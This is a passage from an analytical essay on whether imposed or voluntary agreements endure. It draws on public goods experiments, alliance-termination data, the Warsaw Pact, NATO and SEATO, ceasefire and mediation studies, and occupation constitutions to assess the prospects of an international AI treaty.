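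Langenbach and Tausch's own experiment comes closest to testing whether a rule keeps its force for people who had no part in choosing it, a question every long treaty faces. They recruited 300 people in Bonn to play Tyran and Feld's game once, in groups of three and with the same weak fine. Half the groups formed a first generation, and either voted on the fine or had a random draw decide. Each of the others inherited the result from one of these groups. The inheritors knew whether their rule came from a vote or a draw, but not how much their predecessors had contributed.

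Average contributions, out of 20 points, were as follows:

| How the first generation got its rule | First generation | Inheritors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine chosen by vote | 14.33 | 10.94 |
| Fine imposed at random | 10.05 | 10.45 |
| Fine rejected by vote | 4.03 | 4.70 |
| Fine ruled out at random | 8.10 | 7.93 |

Choosing the fine added about four points for the people who chose it and almost nothing for those who inherited it. An inherited rule worked about as well as an imposed one. Langenbach and Tausch concluded that a rule keeps the benefits of a vote only if people approve it regularly. Governments could renew their consent to a treaty every few years, but each renewal would also be an opportunity to leave.

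The effect of a rejection, by contrast, did not weaken. People whose predecessors had voted the fine down contributed about three points less than people whose predecessors had been denied it by a random draw. Langenbach and Tausch suggest that people may react more strongly to bad news about others' willingness to cooperate than to good news. A failed vote on an AI agreement might therefore leave states less cooperative than no vote at all.

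The inheritors did not know about past contributions. This isolates the effect of the vote, but it is unrealistic, because a new government usually knows whether other states have kept a treaty. Years of compliance might reassure it more than knowing how the treaty was agreed.

A rule may also change how people behave where it does not apply. Langenbach and Tausch cite an earlier experiment in which voting affected how the same people cooperated in a similar situation with no vote. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) asked whether imposed rules also have such effects. Groups of four played two public goods games side by side for 20 periods. The games were identical except that in one, anyone who contributed less than a set minimum lost all their income from that game for the period. The researchers either fixed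 the minimum at the full 20 points or let the group vote on it, with the lowest vote becoming the minimum.

Chosen and imposed rules both raised contributions in the unregulated game, by 30% to 40% of the increase in the regulated one. The effect grew over time in groups that voted but not in groups with an imposed rule, because the voting groups gradually raised their minimum rather than because they had a vote. When Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising minimum on other groups, the effect grew just as much. When they let groups vote only for a minimum of 0 or 20, it did not grow.

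After the 20 periods, when the rule no longer applied, people who had lived under either kind of rule expected more cooperation from others than people who had never had one. They were also more willing to match others' cooperation, even with strangers. A harsh penalty made people in this experiment more willing to cooperate, which is consistent with the theoretical example's assumption that threatening a willing state doesn't make it value restraint less. The результат also gives some support to Young's explanation that an imposed order may outlive its enforcer because obedience can become a habit, although Engl and colleagues measured the habit only minutes after the rule ended.

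### Null results and the Chinese experiment

Markussen and Tyran cite some two dozen papers that found a positive effect of choosing a rule or a leader, and 16 that found no effect, a mixed one or a negative one. They concluded that the advantage of chosen rules is not an established pattern. Counting papers is a crude measure because it gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, but with findings this mixed, the Brown result cannot be treated as typical of all groups and rules.

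Some of the negative results come from people who lose the vote. Markussen and Tyran describe an experiment by Gallier (2020) in which voting made supporters of a weak penalty more cooperative and overruled opponents less cooperative by the same amount, so the overall effect was close to zero. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so it has no overruled minority of states. But a state that signs under pressure is in a similar position to the overruled voters, and so is a domestic opposition that may later take office.

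Voters may also choose rules that serve only themselves. In *The perils of democracy*, DeAngelo, Dubois and Romaniuc (2018) found that players with a vote used it to reward their own group at the expense of poorer outsiders. An agreement among the leading AI powers could likewise be entirely voluntary for its members while placing most of its burdens on everyone else.

In an experiment by Jensen and Markussen (2021), which Markussen and Tyran also describe, voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, because one person's vote reveals more about a small group. This mildly favours an AI agreement between a few major powers.

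The best-known contrary result comes from China, where Vollan and colleagues gave a version of Tyran and Feld's game to 150 students in Beijing and 149 factory workers from Hubei province. Players contributed an average of 47% of their money with no rule, 50% when they voted on a weak fine, and 60% when the experimenters imposed it. In the journal version, Vollan and colleagues (2017) also reported that Chinese participants cooperated most under an imposed rule.

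But the 50% average includes the 63% of groups that voted the fine down. Where the fine was in force, contributions were 59% when the group had chosen it and 60% when the experimenters had imposed it. Imposed rules did better overall mainly because failed votes hurt cooperation, as they did in Bonn. The comparison between groups with a fine in force is the relevant one for the durability of existing agreements, and it shows no advantage for either kind.

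The Chinese players stood out for how well they responded to an imposed fine, contributing 60% compared with 38% in Tyran and Feld's experiment in Switzerland. Vollan and colleagues linked this to attitudes to authority. Imposing the fine worked clearly better than voting on it among players who scored above average on a measure of obedience, but no better among those who scored below average. These results don't show that the Chinese government would accept imposed limits on AI more readily than other governments would. People who defer to their parents, managers or government need not defer to a foreign power, and their government may be even less inclined to.

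### From students to states

Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results were most useful for small settings such as villages, firms and academic departments, and said it was unclear how far they applied to states. The players were individuals deciding for themselves, while a government's decision passes through ministries, legislatures and elections. The stakes were also tiny, with students at Brown earning about $25 on average. The experiments may overstate the value of consent, because people who honour a rule they voted for when cheating would gain them 20 cents may abandon it when they think cheating could win a decisive military advantage.

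Other features of the experiments probably make imposed rules look better than they would between states. Where fines were automatic, the computer detected every violation and always collected the fine. In theory, an imposed agreement is most vulnerable when its enforcer weakens, but these players had no reason to expect that. The "imposer" was also a computer or an experimenter with nothing to gain, and the rule treated all players alike. Many players in the Brown experiment had voted for the fine that the computer then imposed on them. A defeated state is likely to resent its terms more, because they come from a rival and usually favour that rival.

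Players in most of these experiments also could not leave, so the results concern compliance and provide little direct evidence about durability. Dal Bó, in *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, describes an exception by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009). Their players could join an arrangement that made every member contribute everything to a public good, while outsiders enjoyed the good for free. Many people joined, and contributions and earnings rose, but many were unwilling to remain if others stayed outside to free-ride. In Barrett's theory, a few states keep holding back because each gains from doing so, even if outsiders benefit for free. These players often gave up such gains rather than let outsiders benefit at their expense. A voluntary AI agreement that left out one major developer might therefore be more fragile than Barrett's theory predicts.

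The Brown and Bonn experiments also did not test whether a working rule survives when cheating becomes more rewarding, since the reward for cheating stayed the same after the rule took effect. An experiment closer to the AI case would let some players impose terms on others, allow members to leave, and sharply raise the reward for cheating halfway through.

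## Alliance records

Military alliances are a harder test than those experiments, because states stake their security on them and can usually leave. In records of hundreds of alliances, they were more likely to end early after a shift in power or a change in a member's political system. In the most detailed study, alliances between a strong state and a weak one broke less often than others, but the records do not show whether the weak states stayed because they were satisfied or afraid.

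An alliance is a written promise to cooperate if war threatens, so it serves a different purpose from most proposed limits on AI. Duffield (2012) pointed out in *Alliances* that allies protect themselves against outsiders, whereas states sign arms control agreements to protect themselves from each other. Members of an AI treaty would have no common enemy to unite them unless they came to see dangerous AI as one.

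### How 304 alliances ended

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) tracks 304 bilateral alliances, formed between 1816 and 1989, to the end of 2001. It excludes pacts that promised only non-aggression, because these require no active cooperation.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Share | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: a member broke a major promise or left early | 105 | 34% | 8.8 years |
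| Renegotiation: the members replaced their main promises | 75 | 25% | 14.3 years |
| Fulfilment: the alliance ran to its agreed end | 47 | 16% | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence: an outside power took over a member | 33 | 11% | 11.2 years |
| No ending recorded | 44 | 15% | – |

Violated alliances lasted slightly longer on average than fulfilled ones. An alliance's duration is therefore poor evidence that its members were reliable, since a state that keeps a five-year promise for five years is a more reliable partner than one that breaks an open-ended promise after nine. *Allying for Peace* (Long, Nordstrom and Baek, 2007) cites earlier research which found that allies fulfil their commitments about 75% of the time.

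Leeds and Savun then estimated how changes since signing affected the hazard rate of an alliance ending early, through violation or renegotiation. The hazard was 88% higher if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%, 53% higher if either member's political system had become noticeably more or less democratic, and 62% higher if the threat to either member from unfriendly states had fallen by more than 30%. It was 226% higher if a member had formed a new alliance with an outside state, but Leeds and Savun considered this figure misleading because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

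If an alliance has a 5% chance of ending early in any given year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A power shift would raise the yearly risk to 9.4% and cut the chance of lasting ten years to 37%. The effects multiply in this model, so an alliance that went through a power shift, a political change and a fall in threat would have a yearly risk of about 23% and a 7% chance of lasting ten years.

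The threat result is the weakest of these. When Leeds and Savun tried cut-offs other than 30%, the hazard still rose, but the increases could have been due to chance. The abstract of the published version, *Terminating Alliances*, lists power shifts, political change and new alliances as examples of what leads states to break their promises, but not falling threat.

Leeds and Savun's estimates imply that a shift in a member's power raised the hazard of an alliance being violated by about 154%, while the effect on renegotiation of its terms was small and uncertain. This is discouraging for an agreement on AI, where a state's relative position can change within months. However, the estimates don't test the theory that imposed agreements fail when their enforcer declines, because Leeds and Savun treated rises and falls in either member's power alike.

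### Terms that went with fewer violations

Under similar conditions, the hazard of violation was 62% lower for alliances that also covered non-military matters, such as trade or border settlements, and 55% lower for alliances with a democratic member. A state that breaks an agreement with non-military terms loses more than military help. An AI treaty that also gave its members access to chips or shared research might gain strength in the same way.

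Alliances that legislatures or other domestic bodies had to ratify were no less likely to end in violation than those that leaders made by exchanging notes. Ratified alliances were harder to renegotiate, though the evidence for this is weaker.

Alliances with a fixed term or stated conditions for ending had a 168% higher hazard of renegotiation than other alliances, and about the same hazard of violation. The Bonn experiment supported regular renewal, but with the risk that members would use it to leave. The alliance data cannot rule out this risk, because a state that declined to renew would count as having fulfilled its promise.

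States that trust each other may be more willing to add trade clauses to an alliance, and that trust, rather than the clauses, may keep the alliance together. Leeds and Savun acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the conditions that led states to choose it.

### Protection in exchange for influence

The result most relevant to the question of force concerns alliances between a major power and a minor one. Nearly half of the 304 alliances were of this kind, and their hazard of violation was 59% lower than that of alliances between two major or two minor powers. One possible explanation is that strong states can hold weak ones to an agreement.

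Leeds and Savun were testing a different explanation, which the political scientist James Morrow proposed in 1991. In Morrow's account, an unequal alliance is a trade in which the strong state provides protection and the weak state gives up some freedom of action, for example by hosting military bases or following the strong state's foreign policy. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* quotes Morrow's reason for expecting such trades to last. A weak ally can offer bases whether its army grows or shrinks, so changes in its strength hardly affect the bargain. When both allies contribute military strength, a change in either one's strength forces them to divide the benefits again.

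Morrow tested this on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. According to Monotonous Menagerie (2011), a blog that summarises Morrow's article, 76 of them were unequal, and these lasted longer on average than the others in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Miyaoka objected that Morrow underestimated what weak allies contribute. Japan's military spending has risen in most decades since the 1960s, and Japan now supports American forces well beyond its own territory. Yet the area of American bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. Japan became a much stronger ally without taking back the freedom it had traded away, which suggests that the bargain is even more durable than Morrow's reasoning implies.

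Japan also shows how hard it is to separate a bargain from pressure. It signed its first security treaty with the United States in 1951, while American troops still occupied the country, and signed the present one in 1960 as a sovereign state. An alliance can begin as largely imposed and become one that the weaker state wants.

Leeds and Savun's data cannot show how many unequal alliances followed that path, because no variable records whether a state signed under pressure. They also assume that leaders form alliances because they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. Their coding rules counted an alliance as continuing despite apparent violations if both members confirmed that it was in force, so a government that reaffirmed its alliance out of fear looked the same in the data as one that was content with it. A test of coercion would need to compare weak states that signed freely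 with weak states that signed under pressure, with protectors of about equal strength.

Researchers also disagree about whether unequal alliances last longer. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett 1997) compared several theories on 207 alliances and found support for key parts of the idea that states trade protection for influence. But Leeds and Savun report that Bennett's analysis did not confirm Morrow's finding on duration. Bennett's analysis also found no clear link between a change of political system and the end of an alliance. The results may differ because Bennett looked for political changes within the same five-year period as the ending, while Leeds and Savun compared each year with the conditions at signing, which would also pick up slow changes.

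### Age and institutions

Bennett found that the longer an alliance had lasted, the more likely it was to dissolve, with no sign that having had time to build shared habits and organisations helped. This counts against the hope that a treaty will survive on habit once the original reasons for it have gone, as Young suggested of imposed orders.

Age is a crude measure of institutions, since an old alliance may have no staff or headquarters. Leeds and Savun measured one kind of institution directly, the military coordination that an agreement required in peacetime. Each step up their three-level scale roughly doubled the hazard of violation, although they had expected coordination to reduce it. They had no firm explanation. Some ambitious alliances may collapse over the details before they are fully working, as a planned merger between Syria and Libya did soon after 1980. Long and colleagues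 found something similar in fighting between allies. Allies that set up a permanent organisation fought each other sooner than those that did not, although promises of non-aggression and peaceful settlement went with longer peace.

The long-term record is more favorable to institutions. Duffield calculated that defensive alliances lasted an average of 8.7 years between 1815 and 1865 and 17.7 years between 1945 and 1995. Of the 41 defensive alliances whose founding agreements created a permanent bureaucracy, 36 date from after the Second World War. But Duffield notes that earlier wars between the great powers ended nearly all the alliances of their time, and no such war has broken out since the Second World War, so peace may explain the longer lifespans as well as institutions do.

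### The Warsaw Pact

All the alliances Leeds and Savun studied had two members. A treaty on AI would probably have more, so their results may not apply to it. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* reports that states tend to place unreliable allies in alliances with many members, where losing one does less harm. Three large Cold War alliances give some idea of how consent and force work in bigger groups.

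The Soviet Union and seven communist governments in Eastern Europe founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955. In the treaty, members promised to respect each other's independence and not to interfere in each other's domestic affairs. But Soviet troops had helped most of these governments into power, and membership was pressured at best. It still had some appeal. Poland's leaders, for example, valued Soviet backing for their new border with Germany.

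Hungary was the first member to try to leave the Warsaw Pact, when its government announced on 1 November 1956 that it was withdrawing and becoming neutral. Three days later, Soviet forces attacked Budapest and installed a new government that kept Hungary in the pact, so its membership was imposed from then on.

Albania sided with China against the Soviet Union, stopped taking part in the Warsaw Pact in 1961 and formally withdrew in 1968. The Soviet Union cut off aid and broke diplomatic relations but did not invade. An invasion would have been difficult because Yugoslavia and Greece, which were not members, lay between Albania and the rest of the pact.

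In 1968 Czechoslovakia's communist leaders relaxed censorship and promised more political freedom, while assuring Moscow that they would stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded in August anyway. The Soviet government was enforcing communist rule, a demand that went far beyond the treaty's text, so a member could comply with the treaty and still be punished.

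The pact then looked secure for two decades, and in 1985 its members renewed it for another twenty years. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet government let one communist government after another fall without sending in troops. East Germany left in 1990, and the remaining members dissolved the pact on 1 July 1991. Rafferty (2000) writes in *Alliances as Institutions* that they did so "at the earliest opportunity".

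### NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) began in 1949 with twelve members who feared the Soviet Union and, to a lesser degree, a revived Germany. Its members joined voluntarily. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's joint command and told allied troops to leave France. The other members moved NATO's headquarters to Belgium and continued the alliance. Unlike Hungary's attempt to leave the Warsaw Pact, France's partial exit brought no armed response. France remained a party to the treaty throughout and was able to return to the joint command in 2009.

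NATO has doubled from 16 members in 1991 to 32, even though its main purpose seemed to have gone when the Soviet Union collapsed and several prominent scholars predicted that it would fall apart. Duffield explained its survival by the remaining threat from Russia, new dangers such as the wars in the Balkans, and the reassurance that the alliance gave Germany's neighbours. NATO also had a joint command, which was cheaper to adapt to new tasks than to replace. Duffield found little evidence that NATO's own officials had much influence on the decision to keep it. He also warned that NATO is so unusual that generalising from it is likely to mislead.

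The latest strain on NATO comes from its strongest member, the United States. President Donald Trump pressed the allies to spend far more on defence, and the White House now lists their promise to reach 5% of GDP by 2035 among its successes, according to Proto Thema's *Ανησυχίες στο ΝΑΤΟ για το αποτέλεσμα στις ενδιάμεσες*, a Greek news report. Trump also threatened to seize Greenland from Denmark, another member. In April 2026, after most European allies refused to join the American war against Iran, he said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to James Lindsay's *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

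Indian Defense News' *Trump Threatens To Quit NATO* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the American government considered moving troops away from the countries that had refused. It also reported that European officials, with German support, drew up plans to use NATO's command structure to defend themselves if the United States left, although they have no quick replacement for American satellites, missile warning or nuclear protection.

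As of November 2026, the United States was still a member of NATO. IBTimes UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress* reported that a Pentagon review of American forces in Europe was due to finish in December and that diplomats feared further withdrawals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, Charles Kupchan, a former White House adviser on Europe, argued that NATO is more likely to survive than collapse because of shared interests and rising European budgets. Some of the American threats to leave may also be bargaining.

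Still, the episode shows that even a voluntary alliance can depend heavily on one member, and that the others can do little to punish that member if it loses interest. An AI agreement that relied on American chips or American inspectors would have the same weakness.

### SEATO

The United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand signed the treaty that created the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) in 1954 to stop communism from spreading in the region. Nobody forced them to join, though American military aid partly induced Pakistan and Thailand to do so.

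SEATO's members wanted different things. Pakistan hoped for help against India, but the United States limited its promise to cases of communist aggression. Britain and France declined to send troops to the Vietnam War. Pakistan left in 1973, after losing its eastern half in a war in which SEATO did not help it. After communist forces won in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, the remaining members agreed to dissolve the organisation, and it closed in 1977. The treaty stayed in force, and the United States still treats it as a basis for its commitment to defend Thailand. SEATO therefore lasted 23 years if one counts the organisation, or more than 70 if one counts the treaty.

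Rafferty compared NATO, the Warsaw Pact, SEATO and the alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. She argues that when an established alliance disappoints its members, they first try to repair it, then reduce what it does, and dissolve it only if it performs badly and they feel little loyalty to it. SEATO's slow decline fits this pattern. But outsiders can hardly observe loyalty directly, and once members have left, it is easy to conclude that they lacked it.

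### Consent, threat and wealth

SEATO ended even though its members had joined freely, so voluntary membership is not enough to make an alliance last. Force can also hold an alliance together for decades, as it did the Warsaw Pact for 36 years. The three cases are weaker evidence of how much difference consent makes, because the alliances differed in many other ways.

| | Warsaw Pact | NATO | SEATO |
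|---|---|---|---|
| How states joined | Mostly under pressure | Voluntarily | Voluntarily, some for aid |
| Political systems | Communist | Mostly democratic | Mixed |
| Wealth | Poorer than Western Europe | Mostly rich | Very unequal |
| Main threat | The West, especially West Germany | Soviet Union, later Russia | Communism, or India for Pakistan |
| Outcome | Dissolved in 1991 | Still in force | Organisation closed in 1977 |

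By 1991 Eastern Europe had gone through a shift in power, political upheaval and a fall in threat, all of which Leeds and Savun associate with alliances ending early. Even an alliance that these states had joined freely might have ended. NATO's members also saw the threat fall, but they kept their political systems and their wealth. But every former Soviet ally in the Warsaw Pact has since entered NATO, East Germany by uniting with West Germany, so they evidently rejected the alliance led from Moscow but still wanted to belong to one.

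The Warsaw Pact offers better evidence about force, because its members had the same enforcer and similar political systems. Hungary failed to leave when Soviet troops were nearby and ready to fight. Albania succeeded because those troops could not easily reach it. In 1989 hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were still in Eastern Europe, but their government was no longer willing to use them, and the pact was gone within two years. In the earlier model's terms, the penalty had hardly changed, but the chance of suffering it had fallen almost to zero. The pact's renewal in 1985 had given no warning of this. If a group of states forced AI limits on a rival, the rival's signature would be just as poor a guide to what it would do once those states were no longer willing to punish it.

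## Ceasefires and settlements made under outside pressure

Studies of ceasefires identify which agreements were signed under outside pressure, which alliance records do not, so they offer the closest statistical comparison of voluntary and pressured agreements. In these studies, diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down sooner, but military pressure was associated with longer peace. Peace also lasted longer when the winner of a war replaced the loser's government, although researchers dispute how widely that result applies.

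### Why pressed terms come apart

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure, which they called "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires were more likely to last after wars in which the battles had consistently gone one way. Other researchers had looked mainly at the strength of the agreement, such as whether it included monitoring, penalties for violations or rewards for cooperation. Werner and Yuen accepted that these measures help, but argued that they are often inadequate if one side believes a new war would bring it better terms.

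A hypothetical war shows why both results might hold. States A and B are fighting over territory worth 100. If they fought on, A would end up with 70 and B with 30, but each would lose another 10 in the fighting. A will therefore accept any settlement worth at least 60 to it, and B will accept any worth at least 20. Both would accept a settlement that gives A 65 and B 35.

Now suppose outside powers stop the war early, with the territory split evenly, by threatening A with a penalty of 15 if it fights on. War is then worth 45 to A (70 − 10 − 15), so A settles for 50. If the penalty later drops below 10, A does better by attacking.

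As long as the outsiders remain committed, the pressed ceasefire is as strong as the natural one. If A's army grows, both hold until A expects to win more than 75 of the 100. But only the natural one still holds if the outsiders lose interest.

Consistent battle results matter because the two sides must roughly agree on what would happen if they kept fighting. Suppose A expects to win 70 but B thinks A would win only 45. To avoid more fighting, A will accept no less than 60 and B will concede no more than 55, so they cannot settle. A series of victories for A would bring their expectations together. A ceasefire before then may leave both sides believing they gave up too much.

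### Cheap and costly pressure

In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2019) studied the threats and penalties that outsiders direct at one or both sides in a war to stop the fighting. Pechenkina collected original data on all such pressure in a sample of ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001, and distinguished between kinds of pressure by how heavy a burden they put on the states at war. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace.

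In Pechenkina's account, all pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the settlement and wanting to change it, but the type of pressure affects how that side tries to do so. Diplomatic pressure may embarrass a government into stopping a war, but does little to increase what it would lose by fighting another. Crippling pressure does increase those losses, so an unhappy government has more reason to seek better terms through negotiation. In the example, if the penalty fell from 15 to 5 once the world's attention moved on, A would attack. If outsiders had destroyed much of A's air force, A would still have a lot to lose from a new war long after they had left, and would probably ask for new terms instead.

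This partly conflicts with Werner and Yuen's argument because it implies that a large enough penalty can preserve terms one side dislikes. The two sets of results would still be compatible if most of the pressure in Werner and Yuen's cases was diplomatic.

Outsiders do not choose at random which wars to stop, so Pechenkina also used matching, which compares ceasefires made under pressure with the most similar ones made without it. Suppose that, with or without pressure, 60% of ceasefires between old enemies fail and 20% of other ceasefires fail. If 30 of 40 ceasefires made under pressure are between old enemies, but only 15 of 60 made without it are, then 50% of the first group will fail and 30% of the second. Pressure would appear to make ceasefires fail more often. Comparing ceasefires between old enemies only with each other removes this false difference. All of Pechenkina's results held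 after matching.

But matching can account only for factors that researchers have recorded. An outsider willing to use force probably cares more about the war than one that only issues a condemnation, and may also stay longer to protect the peace. Peace may therefore have lasted longer after military pressure partly because the outsiders who applied it were more committed.

The result for economic pressure is harder to apply to AI, although restricting AI chips is the most obvious way to press a state into an agreement. Most economic pressure in Pechenkina's data coincided with diplomatic sanctions, so their effects are hard to separate. Chip restrictions also differ from a general trade embargo because they directly limit a state's ability to train large models. By Pechenkina's reasoning, they might work more like military pressure if the state could not make the chips itself or buy them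 elsewhere.

### Talks that outsiders lead

Outside pressure also seems to make negotiations less productive. In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min studied daily records of battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Of the 189 rounds of talks in those wars, 52 ended the fighting. Talks that the warring states arranged themselves multiplied the odds of the war ending by 11.8, compared with about 2.8 for talks that came from outside pressure.

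Outside pressure became more common after 1945, when new institutions such as the United Nations made it easier to apply. Such pressure led to 27 of the 116 rounds of talks before 1945 (23%) and 49 of the 73 afterwards (67%). Before 1945, states were more likely to start talking when one side was clearly winning. After 1945 this link was no longer statistically significant, but talks still ended wars more often when the recent fighting had favoured one side. That fits Werner and Yuen's finding about consistent battles.

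Min argues that governments normally avoid offering talks because it makes them look weak. When outsiders demand talks, a government that has no interest in peace can attend without looking weak and use the time for other purposes. *Could a U.S. Peace Initiative Backfire in Ukraine?* (Min 2025) uses the first Arab-Israeli war as an example. In 1948 the United Nations called for a truce so that its mediator, Folke Bernadotte, could travel between the capitals. Israel and the Arab states used the break to rearm and regroup, then fought more intensely when it ended.

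Min concluded that the results did not come from outsiders choosing to intervene in the wars that were hardest to end. Of 151 diplomatic interventions in wars after 1945, half came in the first third of the war, before anyone could know that it would be a long one. Outsiders were also no more likely to intervene when the issues at stake were more serious or when more states were fighting.

The test leaves a different problem with the talks that outsiders did not lead. Governments often start such talks because they have already decided to stop fighting, and they would probably have made peace however the talks began. The factor of 11.8 therefore probably overstates how much it helps to leave the initiative to the warring states. Min's figures also measure only whether a war ended, not how long the peace lasted.

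### When the mediator leaves

*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) examined international crises between 1918 and 2001 and found that mediation made it easier for the two sides to reach an agreement in the short run. In the long run, mediation could leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone, because the mediator created artificial incentives that weakened as its influence declined and the two sides' demands changed.

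*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) applies this to mediators who use leverage, meaning threats or promises of help. Leverage can break a deadlock, but Beardsley recommends reserving it for stopping mass killing that is under way or imminent. If the main goal is a peace that will sustain itself, the mediator should do less. The problem is worse when several outsiders apply the pressure, because they must keep coordinating after the agreement. A coalition that pressed a state to limit its AI would also have to keep coordinating.

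Rwanda is Beardsley's example of leverage that went wrong. Outsiders pressed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993, which were meant to end the civil war, and promised a peacekeeping force to guarantee them. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. Hutu extremists, whom the mediators had deliberately left out of the peace process, used the delay to establish their dominance, and in 1994 they carried out a genocide. The case shows the danger of persuading people to rely on a guarantee that outsiders then fail to keep, though one case cannot show that the pressure caused the genocide.

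Heavy leverage worked better in Bosnia, where earlier mediators with little leverage had failed to stop the war. The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke pushed for a settlement while NATO was bombing Serb positions in 1995, and the two sides agreed to the Dayton Accords later that year. In 2013, Beardsley thought Bosnia still ran a real risk of returning to ethnic conflict. It has so far avoided another war, as Pechenkina's results would predict for costly pressure. But foreign troops stayed for decades to help keep the peace, so outsiders may have to remain for a long time after such a settlement.

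Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, mediated the 2005 agreement in Aceh, a province of Indonesia, with no means of rewarding or punishing either side. But Indonesian forces had been gaining ground against the rebels, and the tsunami of December 2004 had created momentum for peace. Beardsley argues that a weak mediator can help parties who are ready to settle but can do little to make them ready. Weak mediators' records will therefore look good partly because the parties they help were already ready to settle.

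Pressing states to sign an agreement is also different from guaranteeing it afterwards. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55% of wars between states. Civil war negotiations always succeeded when an outsider agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. A guarantee can help even when everyone wants peace, because a group that gives up its weapons needs to know that its opponents will not then attack it. Similarly, two AI powers might both want to stop racing but need someone else to check that the other had stopped.

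An agreement that does not last may still be worth having, as with the three-year AI pause imagined earlier. Beardsley concedes that mediation can be better even when the long-term outlook for peace is grim, according to The National's review of his book *The Mediation Dilemma*.

### When the victor replaces the government

A state that wins a war can choose the loser's government as well as dictate terms. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) studied every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer when foreigners had imposed a new regime at the end of the war. This benefit faded over time if they had installed a puppet, but not if they had imposed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement had almost no effect. Reiter adds in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (E-International Relations) that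 imposing a regime maintained peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

Hashimoto (2017), in *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, explained that puppet regimes are a temporary solution because leaders change in both countries, their interests diverge, and old disputes return. A democracy may keep the peace because its institutions help it settle disputes with other democracies. In the earlier theoretical example of two AI rivals, a reluctant state needed an enforcer but a willing one did not. Replacing a regime can make a reluctant state willing, and the change lasts if it does not depend on one leader.

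Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2016 study, which Hashimoto reviewed. They looked at regime changes between 1816 and 2000, including coups and other covert operations in peacetime, and counted later threats and clashes as well as wars between the intervening state and its target. Installing only a new leader was followed by more conflict over the next five or ten years. Installing new institutions as well made no clear difference. Restoring a leader who had recently lost power was followed by less conflict.

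Hashimoto, who co-wrote the 2008 study, objected that the estimated increases in conflict were small, at half a percentage point to two points a year, and that a ten-year limit could hide a lasting benefit. A state that overthrows another's government was also probably already unusually hostile to it, so later clashes may reflect that hostility. The 2008 study reduced this problem by comparing only states that had just fought a war, so it cannot show what regime change does between states at peace.

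Hashimoto also cites evidence that regime change greatly increases the risk of civil war and that imposed democracies often fail. According to a Belfer Center summary of research by Downes and Jonathan Monten, weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to imposed regime change but the least likely to become democracies after it. The leading AI powers are neither weak nor poor, and no rival could realistically occupy the United States or China.

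### Constitutions written under occupation

The rules that occupiers leave behind have not lasted as well as the peace. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* identifies 107 military occupations of independent states and 42 constitutions written during an occupation or within three years of its end. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with about 17 for all constitutions. Most ended before the occupation did or very soon after. Of the few that outlasted it, half were replaced within two years.

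If half the survivors fail within two years, their risk of failing is about 29% a year. A constitution with a constant risk and a typical life of 17 years would face only about 4% to 6% a year. The average lifespans therefore don't show that most of the danger comes when the enforcer leaves. However, there are few survivors, and countries emerging from occupation are unstable for many other reasons.

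Occupation constitutions are also not always imposed. In *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue*, Elkins noted that twelve of them came after the occupation had ended and may have had nothing to do with it. Even constitutions written under occupation can be largely local. When Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in Iraq's 2005 constitution with those in 191 constitutions then in force, the US constitution ranked 176th in similarity.

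Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution lasts if it is self-enforcing, so that even the losers under its rules would rather keep it than risk negotiating a new one. Outside enforcement can prevent a constitution from becoming self-enforcing, because citizens have little reason to resist a government's abuses if they expect a foreign power to do it for them. Cuba's 1902 constitution allowed the United States to intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, and each tried to get the United States to intervene on its side. The guarantees Walter studied helped enemies reach a settlement, but the Cuban case suggests that a permanent guarantor can also give them less reason to make one work.

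Japan's constitution is the main exception. American officials wrote the first draft in a week in February 1946, and the Japanese government had little choice but to accept most of it. Japanese negotiators won some changes, including a second chamber of parliament and the removal of a clause giving the state ultimate ownership of all land. The constitution took effect in 1947 and outlasted the occupation. No government had amended it when Elkins and colleagues wrote some sixty years later.

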